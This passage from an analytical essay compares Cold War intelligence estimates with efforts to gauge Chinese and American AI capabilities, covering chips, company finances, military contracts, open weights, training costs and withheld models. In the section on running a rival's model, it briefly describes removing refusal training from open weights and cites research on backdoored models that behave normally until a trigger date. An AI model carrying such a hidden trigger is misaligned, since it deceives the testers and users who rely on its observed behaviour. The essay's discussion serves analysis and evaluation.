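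Baker, however, is writing about treaties under which a state lets inspectors in, and about training large models on thousands of chips. An intelligence analyst usually has no such access, and copies of a trained model can run in many smaller facilities. An analyst also can't tell from a building whose models run inside it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A count also goes out of date quickly. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, give Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres and expect it to double roughly every nine months. At that rate, a year-old count would be too low by a factor of about 2.5.

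Analysts can estimate how many copies of an AI system the available chips could run, and that estimate is the best physical evidence they have. But this capacity is more like the Soviet missile factories of 1961 than the launchers. What the factories could produce set an upper limit on a force that Soviet leaders had mostly chosen not to build. Chips also set an upper limit, but a more worrying one, because a developer can start running copies on idle chips in an afternoon, whereas the Soviet Union would have needed years to turn spare factory capacity into missiles on launchers.

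## Working out who builds the systems when the developers are companies

A count of a country's chips doesn't show who decides what runs on them. That question hardly came up with Soviet missiles, because the state owned every factory and was the only customer for an ICBM. An analyst studying AI has to find out which organisations build the best models, where their money comes from, and what their government can make them do.

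### Why finding the plant was most of the work

Soviet weapons passed through a chain of state bodies. Ministries ran the factories. Design bureaus, engineering offices often next door to a factory, designed the weapons and supervised the first ones off the line. Above them, the Military Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) coordinated the work. According to 2019 slides by Milton Leitenberg, an arms control researcher at the University of Maryland, the VPK oversaw every phase of every Soviet weapon, from building the facility to delivering the finished weapon.

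For ICBMs the chain had few possible starting points. Sergei Korolev's bureau designed the SS-6 in Kaliningrad, beside Plant 88, the factory to which American analysts had traced the prototypes. Mikhail Yangel's bureau designed the SS-7 in Dnepropetrovsk, in Ukraine, beside a large missile factory. The two men competed for orders from a single government, so once analysts had found a factory that made ICBMs, they knew who had ordered the missiles and who would get them.

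In an account of how it analysed Soviet science and technology, the CIA describes the Soviet Union as a police state that restricted travel and foreign contacts and had effective air defences. Ordinary espionage and reconnaissance produced too little, so the agency developed remote sensors. It ended up with good pictures of buildings but very little contact with the people in them. The situation with AI companies is nearly the reverse. A photograph of the head office is almost useless, but executives give interviews, publish prices and recruit in public.

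### What a stock exchange listing reveals

American analysts had to make up names for Soviet missiles because they didn't know the real ones, but AI models usually come with the developer's name. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, Z.ai makes GLM, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes Qwen. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, a September 2026 overview in The Korea Times, covers four Chinese developers, these three and DeepSeek.

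The name on a model reveals much less about who owns or supports the company. DeepSeek's parent is High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with no listed shares, so it doesn't have to publish accounts. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* places both firms in a heavily state-subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou, and mentions online speculation that the state supports DeepSeek, encouraged by the company's presence in Beijing. Neither location is strong evidence of state support, because many firms in such a corridor get subsidies and an AI company has ordinary reasons to hire in Beijing.

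Much more is on record about Z.ai. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and on 8 January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares, in Hong Kong. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million and had doubled every year since 2022. Investors valued it at $7 billion when it listed and at about $65 billion by mid-July. All this takes up a few lines of background in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report that is mostly about testing the company's newest model. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models.)

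Cold War analysts had no published accounts for Soviet missile factories. Analysts today have them for Z.ai, though they are useful only up to a point. If an accelerator costs $30,000, Z.ai's entire 2025 revenue would have bought 3,500 of them, with nothing left for salaries or electricity. A company that trains advanced models and also runs them for customers probably needs many more, so most of its money must come from elsewhere, and its stock market listing is a likely source. Selling new shares worth 2 percent of the company at July's price would raise $1.3 billion, about twelve times its 2025 revenue. The share price is therefore a better guide than sales to how large a model the company could afford next year, though share prices can fall quickly.

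Companies also disclose things because it is good for business. In *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a 2026 Freeman Spogli Institute podcast interview, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, explained why a Chinese firm might give its model away. A free model can bring a company like Alibaba customers for its cloud services, and smaller developers can charge for running the model and for the scaffold around it.

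Her counterpart at Anthropic, Tarun Chhabra, added that the heads of Chinese AI companies complain one after another about a lack of computing power. A Soviet ministry would have classified such a shortage. JPMorganChase says that neither governments nor companies have an incentive to disclose their progress or constraints, which seems too strong for companies that need investors and customers. But a company can also gain from complaining, since a chip shortage gives it an excuse for a weaker model and a reason to ask for help. Chhabra has an interest too, because Anthropic supports the export controls that the complaints seem to justify. He also mentioned that Z.ai and Moonshot were struggling to serve everyone who wanted their latest models, which is better evidence because customers notice when they can't get access.

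### What company records leave out

A company's accounts don't record telephone calls from a ministry. The list of shareholders doesn't help much either, because Chinese government funds often take minority stakes in AI companies and leave control with the board. An analyst who finds the state among the investors still doesn't know whether it has ever asked the company for anything.

Writers on China disagree about how much the state directs AI development. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, describes a national system in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards for testing models, and expects firms like Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to apply breakthroughs on a large scale. On this view, the Communist Party wants AGI as well as useful applications. A piece in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and strategy, argues that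 market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does, citing price wars that wipe out profits, founders who poach one another's researchers, and provincial governments that finance rival companies.

These two views are largely compatible, since companies can compete for customers while using computing centres that the state paid for. The disagreement matters when a firm has to choose between a profitable product and a military job, and its published accounts are unlikely to show why it chose as it did. Because the provinces are rivals, "the Chinese state" is also several investors with different aims, which was much less true of the body that ordered the SS-6.

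There is some evidence of state control over releases and travel. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public services that could sway opinion. The measures exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so an analyst can learn little from them about what happens to a company's best unreleased model. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Soviet travel rules were far stricter. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, writes that only a handful of the most trusted biological weapons scientists could travel abroad.

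Chhabra expects Beijing to become uneasy about open-weight models once they are good enough at hacking, since anyone could turn them against Chinese systems. This is a competitor's forecast, but if several Chinese developers stopped publishing weights at about the same time, without an obvious commercial reason, a government instruction would be a likely explanation.

It is even harder to find out whether a firm's best work goes to the state first. Public statements give a partial answer for American firms. Chhabra said the US government's position is that frontier models with fewer safeguards should go only to users the developer knows and trusts, and that the government now tests the safeguards on capable models meant for everyone. Some American officials therefore work with these models before the public does. A Chinese company that showed its army a model early would have good reasons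 to keep quiet about it, and its accounts would at most include a payment.

### What the Chinese and American militaries buy

Contract notices are the best public evidence of military use. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices from 2023 and 2024 in which the Chinese military announced the winner of an AI-related contract. They found 1,560 winning organisations and examined the 338 that had won at least twice. State-owned companies and institutes with long-standing military ties held eleven of the top fifteen places, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned firms or the research institutions. Two-thirds of the companies were founded after 2010.

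Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that listed a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. That is enough to adapt software or supply some equipment, but far too little to develop a frontier model. The number of notices rose by about a fifth between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024.

McFaul and colleagues note that their data leaves out classified purchases and depends on what companies report about their own ownership. Many of the supposedly private vendors almost certainly have indirect ties to the state. The most worrying limit for an estimator is that a company that does well on a public contract can go on to win invitation-only contracts, which the public doesn't see. The notices may therefore record a firm's entry into military work but not its later, more important work. Defense One (2025), reporting on the study, said that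 having so many small suppliers makes it harder for the United States to track new Chinese weapons. In 1960, by contrast, the agencies based their missile projections on the output of one factory or two.

Open weights make it even harder to tell who builds the systems. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* documents the Chinese military and police buying tools that run on DeepSeek's models, with private firms ahead of state-owned ones in the military orders. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, from the same Georgetown centre as McFaul and colleagues, also describes military use of Chinese language models. But anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and sell the army a system that runs on them, without DeepSeek's involvement or knowledge. The purchases are therefore good evidence that the Chinese military can use these models, but weak evidence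 that DeepSeek works for it.

The Pentagon keeps a list, required by Congress, of firms it considers to be supporting the Chinese military. Asia Times reports that the Pentagon has added Alibaba and Baidu, a search company that also develops AI. An analyst should treat a listing as another office's judgement. If that office relied on the same contract notices the analyst used, counting the listing as separate confirmation would use the same evidence twice.

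American AI companies have military customers too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Pentagon awards in 2025 to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Of the two executives in the Freeman Spogli interview, Sasha Baker had been acting under-secretary of defence for policy, and Chhabra had coordinated technology policy on the National Security Council staff. Chhabra described part of his job at Anthropic as getting the best technology to the US government for national security purposes. A Chinese analyst could use public facts alone to argue that these companies are arms of the American state, and the case would look about as strong as the American one against Alibaba.

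Chinese military researchers have linked a private company's AI to state power before. In 2016 and 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's best players of the board game Go. DeepMind was a London company owned by Google's parent. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao, which found that these researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American power and saw private firms' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities".

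Their reading was wrong about who had ordered AlphaGo, but Patell and Guest give reasons not to dismiss it. A government can buy what a company has built, and it may work more closely with the companies later. Even a false belief matters, because a rival may act on it. Chinese officials still connect American products with threats to the state. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 the head of China's state security ministry named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as tools that could help people find and exploit software weaknesses.

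### Biopreparat

The closest Cold War parallel to this problem was the Soviet biological weapons programme, where scientists worked on weapons inside organisations that also sold ordinary medicines. For about forty years, Western agencies suspected that the programme existed, but they learned its size and structure only when insiders defected.

In one of their first estimates, *The Probability of Soviet Employment of BW and CW*, a National Intelligence Estimate for 1951 to 1954, the agencies judged it "highly probable" that the Soviets had an extensive programme to develop biological agents. Lexow and Hoptman later explained part of the reason for this confidence in *The Enigma of Soviet BW*, a secret CIA article from the 1960s. Analysts presumed that the Soviet Union would have a large programme because the United States had one and Japan had run one during the war. This is mirror-imaging,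 the assumption that a rival will choose what one would choose oneself.

Analysts also had a lead from a former German intelligence officer named Hirsch, who in 1951 drew on wartime files to report that the Soviets had tested biological weapons on Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea in the 1930s. The island was remote, dry and easy to guard. In 1957 high-altitude photographs showed more than 150 buildings there in two groups, with barracks for about 1,400 people, a walled compound that looked like laboratories, and five sites to the south, each with a tower.

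Analysts immediately took the site for a biological test range, then began to have doubts. Its grids for measuring how an agent spreads were small and unlike those at the Soviet chemical range or at American ranges. It had no sophisticated landing strip for the aircraft such tests would need, and people seemed to live on a smaller island downwind. The analysts considered and rejected several other explanations, including a missile site, a prison and fish processing. They were certain only that the site was military. Photographs from 1959 didn't resolve the question. Lexow and Hoptman reported "no firm evidence" of an offensive programme, and reasoned that a highly developed one should have come to light by then, as the nuclear and chemical programmes had.

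The first guess had been right. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, confirms that the island was the Soviet test site and, after it reopened in the 1950s, the country's only open-air one. Careful work on good photographs had led the analysts away from that guess, partly because they expected a Soviet range to look like an American one.

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a convention banning them. The Soviet leadership had already ordered a new programme in 1971. According to Smithson, it did so after the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov urged the use of modern biotechnology to make weapons, and in 1973 it set up Biopreparat as the civilian cover. Biopreparat formally answered to the ministry for the medical and microbiological industries, but the Defence Ministry funded it,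 supervised it and supplied most of its staff.

Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear Blindness* that Biopreparat had 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 employees. Smithson counts just under 40 facilities and about 30,000 people on weapons work. Many of the facilities made medicines and veterinary products for sale at home and abroad, but Davis writes that civilian work never took up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. Officials told the public that an institute did civilian research, told some insiders that it worked on defence against germ weapons, and told a few people the truth. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, 30 people had the highest clearance, according to the University of Maryland slides.

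Meanwhile, Western agencies were no longer looking as hard for biological weapons. After 1969, Davis writes, governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and moved specialists to other work. Anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979, yet a senior British official in that period still called the biological threat nebulous.

By January 1984 the American agencies had changed their minds. CIA's *New Directions in Soviet BCW Agent Development and Their Implications* (1984), a special National Intelligence Estimate, concluded that the Soviets were using genetic engineering to develop new agents. One of the agencies' reasons was that Soviet molecular genetics had advanced very quickly, with strong official support, in a country whose research usually lagged. The Defense Intelligence Agency made the accusation public in 1986 in its booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*. The agencies had got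 the main point right before any senior insider defected, although not all their evidence was good. The 1984 estimate cited "Yellow Rain", supposed toxin attacks in Southeast Asia, but Leitenberg's slides state that the Soviets produced no toxins of that kind.

According to the same estimate, satellites couldn't settle the matter because the programme didn't need special factories or storage sites that a camera could pick out. The Soviets could probably begin large-scale production within days or weeks, and even inspectors on the ground might not catch them in time. Scientific evidence alone could hardly separate weapons research from drug development, so establishing intent would be "a critical factor". An SS-6 launch site was easy to tell from a civilian facility, but Smithson notes that laboratories and fermenters of the same types as the programme's make medicines, dairy products and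 alcohol all over the world.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes in Leningrad, defected in October 1989. British and American officials questioned him for months and confronted Moscow privately in May 1990. Ken Alibek, then a senior figure in Biopreparat, took the Soviet reply to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew that none of it was true. A British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and Soviet officials lied to the visitors about what they were seeing.

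Alibek, who defected in 1992, had been Biopreparat's deputy director and one of the few people who could see the whole programme. In *Biohazard*, he calls it the largest and most advanced biological weapons establishment in the world, with hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox in stock. Analysts could not have inferred quantities this large from rapid progress in genetics.

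The defectors' accounts still left large gaps. Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers didn't have the clearances to learn how the leadership made its decisions, and the official documents remain secret. Experts also disagree about the weapons. Davis writes that the Soviets had ICBM warheads filled with plague before 1985. Leitenberg rejects this in his slides because the claim doesn't appear in the records of Alibek's questioning and American intelligence doesn't believe it.

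Soviet officials misread the Americans in turn. According to Davis, they didn't believe the United States would be so foolish as to give up its own weapons. An American deception campaign in the late 1960s had falsely implied that a secret programme existed. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, reports their view that the campaign may have strengthened this belief, though Leitenberg's slides note that none of the available Politburo documents mention it.

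### How well Biopreparat fits a company that sells to the public

The 1984 estimate's account of dual use, meaning technology with both civilian and military purposes, applies almost unchanged to AI. A data centre looks the same from above whatever the AI copies running in it are doing. But its operator can give them new work in minutes, whereas the agencies expected the Soviets to need days or weeks to begin producing a warfare agent.

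The institutions are much less alike. The Soviet leadership created Biopreparat as a cover for weapons work, and the Defence Ministry paid for it. Z.ai has shareholders who can sell, customers who can leave and competitors who want its researchers. The known military purchases also look too small to support the industry. The priced notices that McFaul and colleagues found total about five times Z.ai's revenue for one year, spread over two years and many hundreds of suppliers. Classified contracts could change this, but they would have to be very large to make civilian sales a mere cover.

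Selling to the public proves little by itself, since Biopreparat did that too. But customers who bought Biopreparat's veterinary products learned nothing about anthrax, whereas anyone who uses GLM-5.2 can measure the same general ability that a military customer would want. An estimator can therefore test released models directly and concentrate on looking for hidden customers and anything the company hasn't released.

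Recruiting insiders would also work differently. Biopreparat kept its work within one system, so a deputy director could describe all of it. If an army institute downloads open weights and adapts them on its own computers, even the most senior defector from the developer couldn't reveal the result, so the person to recruit would be at the institute. For a model that the developer keeps to itself, the company's own staff are still the best source, and they are easier to reach than Soviet scientists were. Researchers change employers, and War on the Rocks describes Chinese founders taking researchers from one another, which makes secrets harder to keep.

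Published accounts would also allow a check that nobody could make on Biopreparat. An analyst can add up the computing power that a developer appears to have and subtract what its customers and known models would need. A large remainder might mean secret work for the state, but it might also mean an unannounced model, idle chips or a mistake in the estimate. As with the fermenters, the analyst would need other evidence to tell which.

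## Reading open papers and open weights, and judging what is held back

Unexplained computing power is a weak clue to secret work, so an analyst does better to start with what a developer has published. Chinese developers publish a lot. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven that release capable systems with open weights.

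### What a technical paper gives away

Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3, its largest model, online on 27 July 2026 with a 47-page technical report, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. The first things to learn from such a release are the model's size and layout. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. Only 104 billion are active for any one token, because K3 is a "mixture of experts". Moonshot divided much of the model into 896 blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of them.

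An analyst can turn these numbers into hardware. Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format, half a byte each, so 2.8 trillion of them fill about 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which means that a single set of weights needs at least 18 of them. Speed takes one more step. Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every active parameter, or 208 billion in all, and an H100 is rated at about 2,000 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision:

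2,000 trillion ÷ 208 billion ≈ 9,600 tokens per second at full speed

If chips reach 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed, as Epoch AI assumes, each H100 produces about 480 to 2,900 tokens a second. An analyst needs this figure to calculate the number of running copies, and can estimate it for K3 before running the model.

A release can also reveal where a developer's designs are heading. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) takes K3's layer structure from the published configuration file. Of K3's 93 layers (successive stages of processing), 69 use a method of relating each token to earlier ones that needs less computation, and 24 use a fuller method that needs more. Moonshot had used almost the same proportion, 7 of the fuller layers in 27, in an earlier model one fifty-eighth the size. An analyst who had studied the smaller model could have guessed this part of K3's layout, though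 not how capable K3 would be.

Some clues are incidental. Moonshot AI's release announcement, *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"), reports how fast one piece of the company's software runs on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. So Moonshot's engineers have H20s and find it worthwhile to tune software for them. This doesn't show which chips trained K3. American officials have accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia hardware, and the company had not publicly responded when Digital Trends covered the release in *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

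Author lists are useful too. Researchers at the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. An American official who assumed Chinese AI depended on people trained in the United States could have learned otherwise from the papers' title pages.

Training data is usually the least documented part of a release. Moonshot did not publish its full training data or every part of the training process, so outsiders can't tell from the release whether the company trained K3 on the outputs of American models, as officials also allege. They also can't easily check Moonshot's claim that it now gets about 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power, because they would have to repeat its training runs.

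The claimed cost of training gets the most attention and is easy to misread. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, the model from which it made R1 a month later, and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. Its technical report explains the sum. The training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, another chip made for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

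2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. An outsider can check whether that was enough to train V3. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At their rated 8-bit speed, the chips could have done 2 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. They therefore needed to run at only 16 percent of their rated speed, which is believable for a large training run.

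The figure could therefore be accurate and still mislead. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that it leaves out earlier research and experiments, and that later analyses questioned DeepSeek's mostly self-reported claims. The figure also leaves out the cost of buying the chips. At $30,000 each, 2,048 of them cost $61 million, eleven times the published figure.

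Many people compared DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure with estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. GPT-4 was much older, and training gets cheaper every year. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, prepared for a congressional hearing on DeepSeek, Fist (2025) made a fairer comparison with American models of similar ability trained about eight months earlier. He still found about a tenfold difference, so DeepSeek's efficiency was real, though much of its fame came from a bad comparison.

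### Running a rival's model on one's own machines

Published weights let outsiders test a model directly instead of relying on the developer's claims in a technical paper. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the newest DeepSeek model in April 2026, by running the weights on cloud servers it controlled. For GLM-5.2 that summer, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and avoided Z.ai's own service and other companies' hosted versions, which might have given different results. A tester who controls the servers knows exactly which model is answering and can keep the questions secret from the developer.

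A tester can set up a rival's model badly and blame the rival for the result. To rule this out, CAISI repeated some of the developers' published tests and checked that the scores matched. It also tested a version of GLM-5.2 with its numbers stored at lower precision, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers.

The matching scores are evidence that the developers reported those results honestly, but not that they chose a representative set of tests. V4 Pro appeared to trail the American frontier by about two months on the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, and by about eight months on CAISI's.

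Anyone with the weights can also do things the developer might not want, such as training the model further on secret military material or removing the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. CAISI tested refusals only by changing the prompts, and it treats the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

An analyst can't read a model's abilities off its weights as an engineer reads a blueprint. The weights are trillions of numbers, and the analyst usually has to run the model to find out what it does with a particular input. Fist warned Congress that a developer could therefore hide a backdoor that testers have no good way of finding. He cited Anthropic research in which researchers trained models to behave normally until a particular condition held, such as a date passing. An analyst who has all of a model's weights can therefore miss behavior that appears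 only later.

### The MiG-25 at Hakodate

Cold War analysts rarely got hold of a rival's newest weapon in working order. One exception came on 6 September 1976, when the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko landed a MiG-25 interceptor at Hakodate in northern Japan and asked for asylum in the United States.

American analysts had been studying the MiG-25 from a distance for about a decade. The Soviets had used versions of it to set speed and altitude records and shown it at an air show near Moscow in 1967. Its large wings and air intakes looked like those of a powerful, agile fighter. In 1973 the US Air Force Secretary, Robert Seamans, called it probably the best interceptor in production anywhere, and fear of it helped the Air Force argue for its own new fighter, the F-15. Japan let American specialists examine the aircraft, run its engines and radar on the ground, and take it apart. Belenko explained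 how Soviet pilots flew it.

| Feature | What analysts had inferred from a distance | What the inspection and the pilot revealed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airframe | light, with much titanium | mostly steel, and very heavy |
| Large wings | built for tight turns in a dogfight | needed to carry the weight; poor at tight turns |
| Top speed | Mach 3.2, from radar tracking over the Middle East | about Mach 2.8; going faster could ruin the engines |
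| Range | long | short, with a combat radius of about 300 km by Belenko's account |
| Electronics | assumed to be modern | largely vacuum tubes, with a radar strong enough to overcome much jamming |

The photographs and radar tracks were accurate. The wings were large, and a MiG-25 probably had flown at Mach 3.2. But analysts wrongly assumed that Soviet engineers would build such an aircraft from the materials an American company would use. They couldn't tell the aircraft's weight from a photograph, and the weight explained both the large wings and the short range.

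Published weights resemble that MiG-25, except that the analyst can keep them. Japan sent the aircraft back in crates after about ten weeks, but CAISI can keep GLM-5.2 indefinitely, run as many copies as it can afford, and test the model again in a year with a better scaffold. But the American specialists could see that the MiG was made of steel just by looking, and nothing about AI weights is so obvious.

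The aircraft at Hakodate didn't show how many others the Soviets had or what would replace them, though its pilot, Belenko, could say that they were working on a successor. An open-weight model's weights likewise contain no information about the developer's next model, or about a better one the developer may already have, and they don't come with a defector who can be questioned.

### DeepSeek R1 as a test of warning

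In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised American officials and investors, even though the evidence about this rival was mostly public. It released R1 with open weights on 20 January. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Taboga puts it roughly level with OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science, at less than a tenth of the price per token of OpenAI's comparable model. Share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, when Nvidia lost 17 percent.

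DeepSeek had published the cost figure with V3 in December, a month before it alarmed investors. In November, the company had let the public try an early version of R1.

There were earlier signs as well. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* notes that Chinese media had run admiring profiles of the company since 2023, the year it was founded, describing its ambition to build AGI. DeepSeek's home city of Hangzhou offered model developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) towards computing costs. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained in a Chinese-language interview in July 2024 that he wanted to design new kinds of models suited to China's limited supply of chips, while most Chinese companies were content to adapt existing models such as Meta's.

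Some of these clues look better in hindsight than they would have at the time. China has many start-ups with flattering press coverage, and a city subsidy narrows the search only to a city. The technical evidence was stronger. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, had written about DeepSeek's capabilities several times, and some Pentagon employees had apparently used its chatbot by autumn 2024.

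Many specialists, then, already knew about DeepSeek. Institutional Investor's *Why DeepSeek's Models Blindsided U.S. Tech Illuminati and Market Whizzes* calls the company "an open secret to many" and finds the surprise odd, because AI companies and stock analysts routinely read competitors' papers. Its first explanation is that Americans assumed their lead was too large to overcome. If so, people probably read DeepSeek's papers but treated them as a curiosity, much as analysts who expected an American-style range found the 1957 photographs of the biological test site less convincing.

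Fist blames a lack of technical staff. He told Congress that DeepSeek's research was public and its dependence on American chips was known, but the government's first reaction relied on DeepSeek's own account because nobody in Washington could quickly produce an independent one. Rules also made it hard for the intelligence analysts responsible for warning to consult people at American companies who had read the papers. The Cipher Brief reports that analysts had to clear "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before approaching the companies, because the agencies treated such contact as collecting foreign intelligence.

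It isn't certain that the intelligence agencies missed DeepSeek. Much of their work is classified, and officials who "professed to have been surprised", as The Cipher Brief puts it, may have ignored a warning. The agencies might also have been right to stay calm. Fist judged DeepSeek's best models to be about eight months behind the American frontier, which makes R1 much less of a leap than Sputnik. The investors who sold Nvidia because they thought the world would need fewer chips were wrong, at least for the next eighteen months. Taboga finds that use of open and closed models both grew and that demand for accelerators did not fall. (He warns that other news, including company earnings, also moved prices that week.)

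JPMorganChase draws a different lesson, that R1 revealed how much of the competition "had been happening out of view". It was out of policymakers' view, but V3's paper and weights had been available to anyone for weeks. In January 2025 the government had the evidence but lacked people with the time, training and permission to interpret it, whereas in 1960 the agencies had plenty of analysts but hardly any evidence about ICBM sites.

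Fist proposed a government team that would predict the abilities of unreleased models from weights, papers, code and indirect signs. The team would need people who had worked on frontier models. He noted that many of them are in their twenties, while the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45. Such a team could have warned about R1, but it would have much less evidence if a developer published nothing.

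### Why a release is only a lower bound

Developers decide what to release and when, so published models are a biased sample of what they have. A released model proves that its developer can do at least that much. The developer may also have a better model that is still in training, or that it is keeping for itself or a few customers.

Even a short delay in releasing weights can limit outside testing, as it did with Kimi K3. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. For those eleven days, outsiders could use K3 only through Moonshot's own service. On 23 July, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their cyber tests, and their overall cyber score for K3 rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The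 score's margin of error was wider than for any other model they compared. Clark reported in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were out.

Others reacted to K3 before anyone outside Moonshot could examine it. The day after the announcement, the Axios story *China just erased America's AI lead* relied largely on rankings from Arena, a site that compares models. Shares in Z.ai fell 35 percent between 15 and 17 July, though Taboga cautions that other events also disturbed the markets. Investors reacted to K3 almost immediately, whereas they had taken several days to react to R1, whose weights they could have downloaded at once.

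The gap between a developer's best model and its best release depends partly on what the developer gains by releasing. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports the argument that a company short of chips benefits from publishing weights, because cloud providers then run the model on their own hardware and the company's influence grows. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after K3 came out because it couldn't serve everyone. Such a company has little reason to hold back its best model, while one with plenty of chips and paying customers can wait to release.

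American companies have openly held models back. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, without releasing it to the public. JPMorganChase, one of the testers, explains in a footnote to its public report on the AI competition that the report leaves out whatever the bank learned from testing Mythos, so readers know that better evidence exists but don't have it.

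In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on a benchmark that measures how well models build working attacks on a web browser's software. Opus 4.8, Anthropic's strongest publicly available model in that comparison, scored 38 percent. A Chinese analyst who could test only the models Anthropic sold would have badly underestimated the company's capabilities. According to JPMorganChase, some people in China called Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek".

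American analysts have the same problem with China. Carlos Perez, a director at the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that aren't public, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger" than comparisons suggest. He gave no evidence about any particular model, and hidden Chinese models could only make the gap smaller than it looks. The gap is larger than it looks if American developers are hiding more. If American developers held back their best models for six months on average and Chinese developers for two, a comparison of public releases would understate the American lead by four months.

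In its October 2026 post *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Rival analysts can run that check themselves and be confident that the results are correct, but they have only OpenAI's word for how the model produced them.

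The manuscripts also leave out the failures. If the model solved 722 of 1,000 problems it tried, it is far better at mathematics than if it solved 722 of 100,000. An analyst would also want to know how much computing each result took and how often people stepped in to help. Soviet engineers couldn't hide failed missile tests so well, because American radar tracked a missile whether or not it reached Kamchatka. The manuscripts are strong evidence that OpenAI had at least one model of this quality by October 2026, but much weaker evidence of how reliable it was. OpenAI warned that results without computer-checked proofs might contain errors.

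### What silence means

A developer that publishes nothing may be working on something important. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov correctly drew this conclusion about Western work on nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched foreign journals in a university library at Voronezh for responses to the discovery. He found none, and noticed that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. In April he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working secretly on a bomb, and urged him to start a Soviet programme.

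American physicists had in fact been withholding papers on fission since 1940, at first voluntarily. Flerov's letter wasn't Moscow's only evidence, because Soviet spies had already reported on British plans for a bomb, and historians disagree about how much the letter influenced Stalin. But its reasoning was excellent. Physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission in 1939, and it was hard to think of an innocent reason for so many of them to lose interest in such an exciting subject at the same time.

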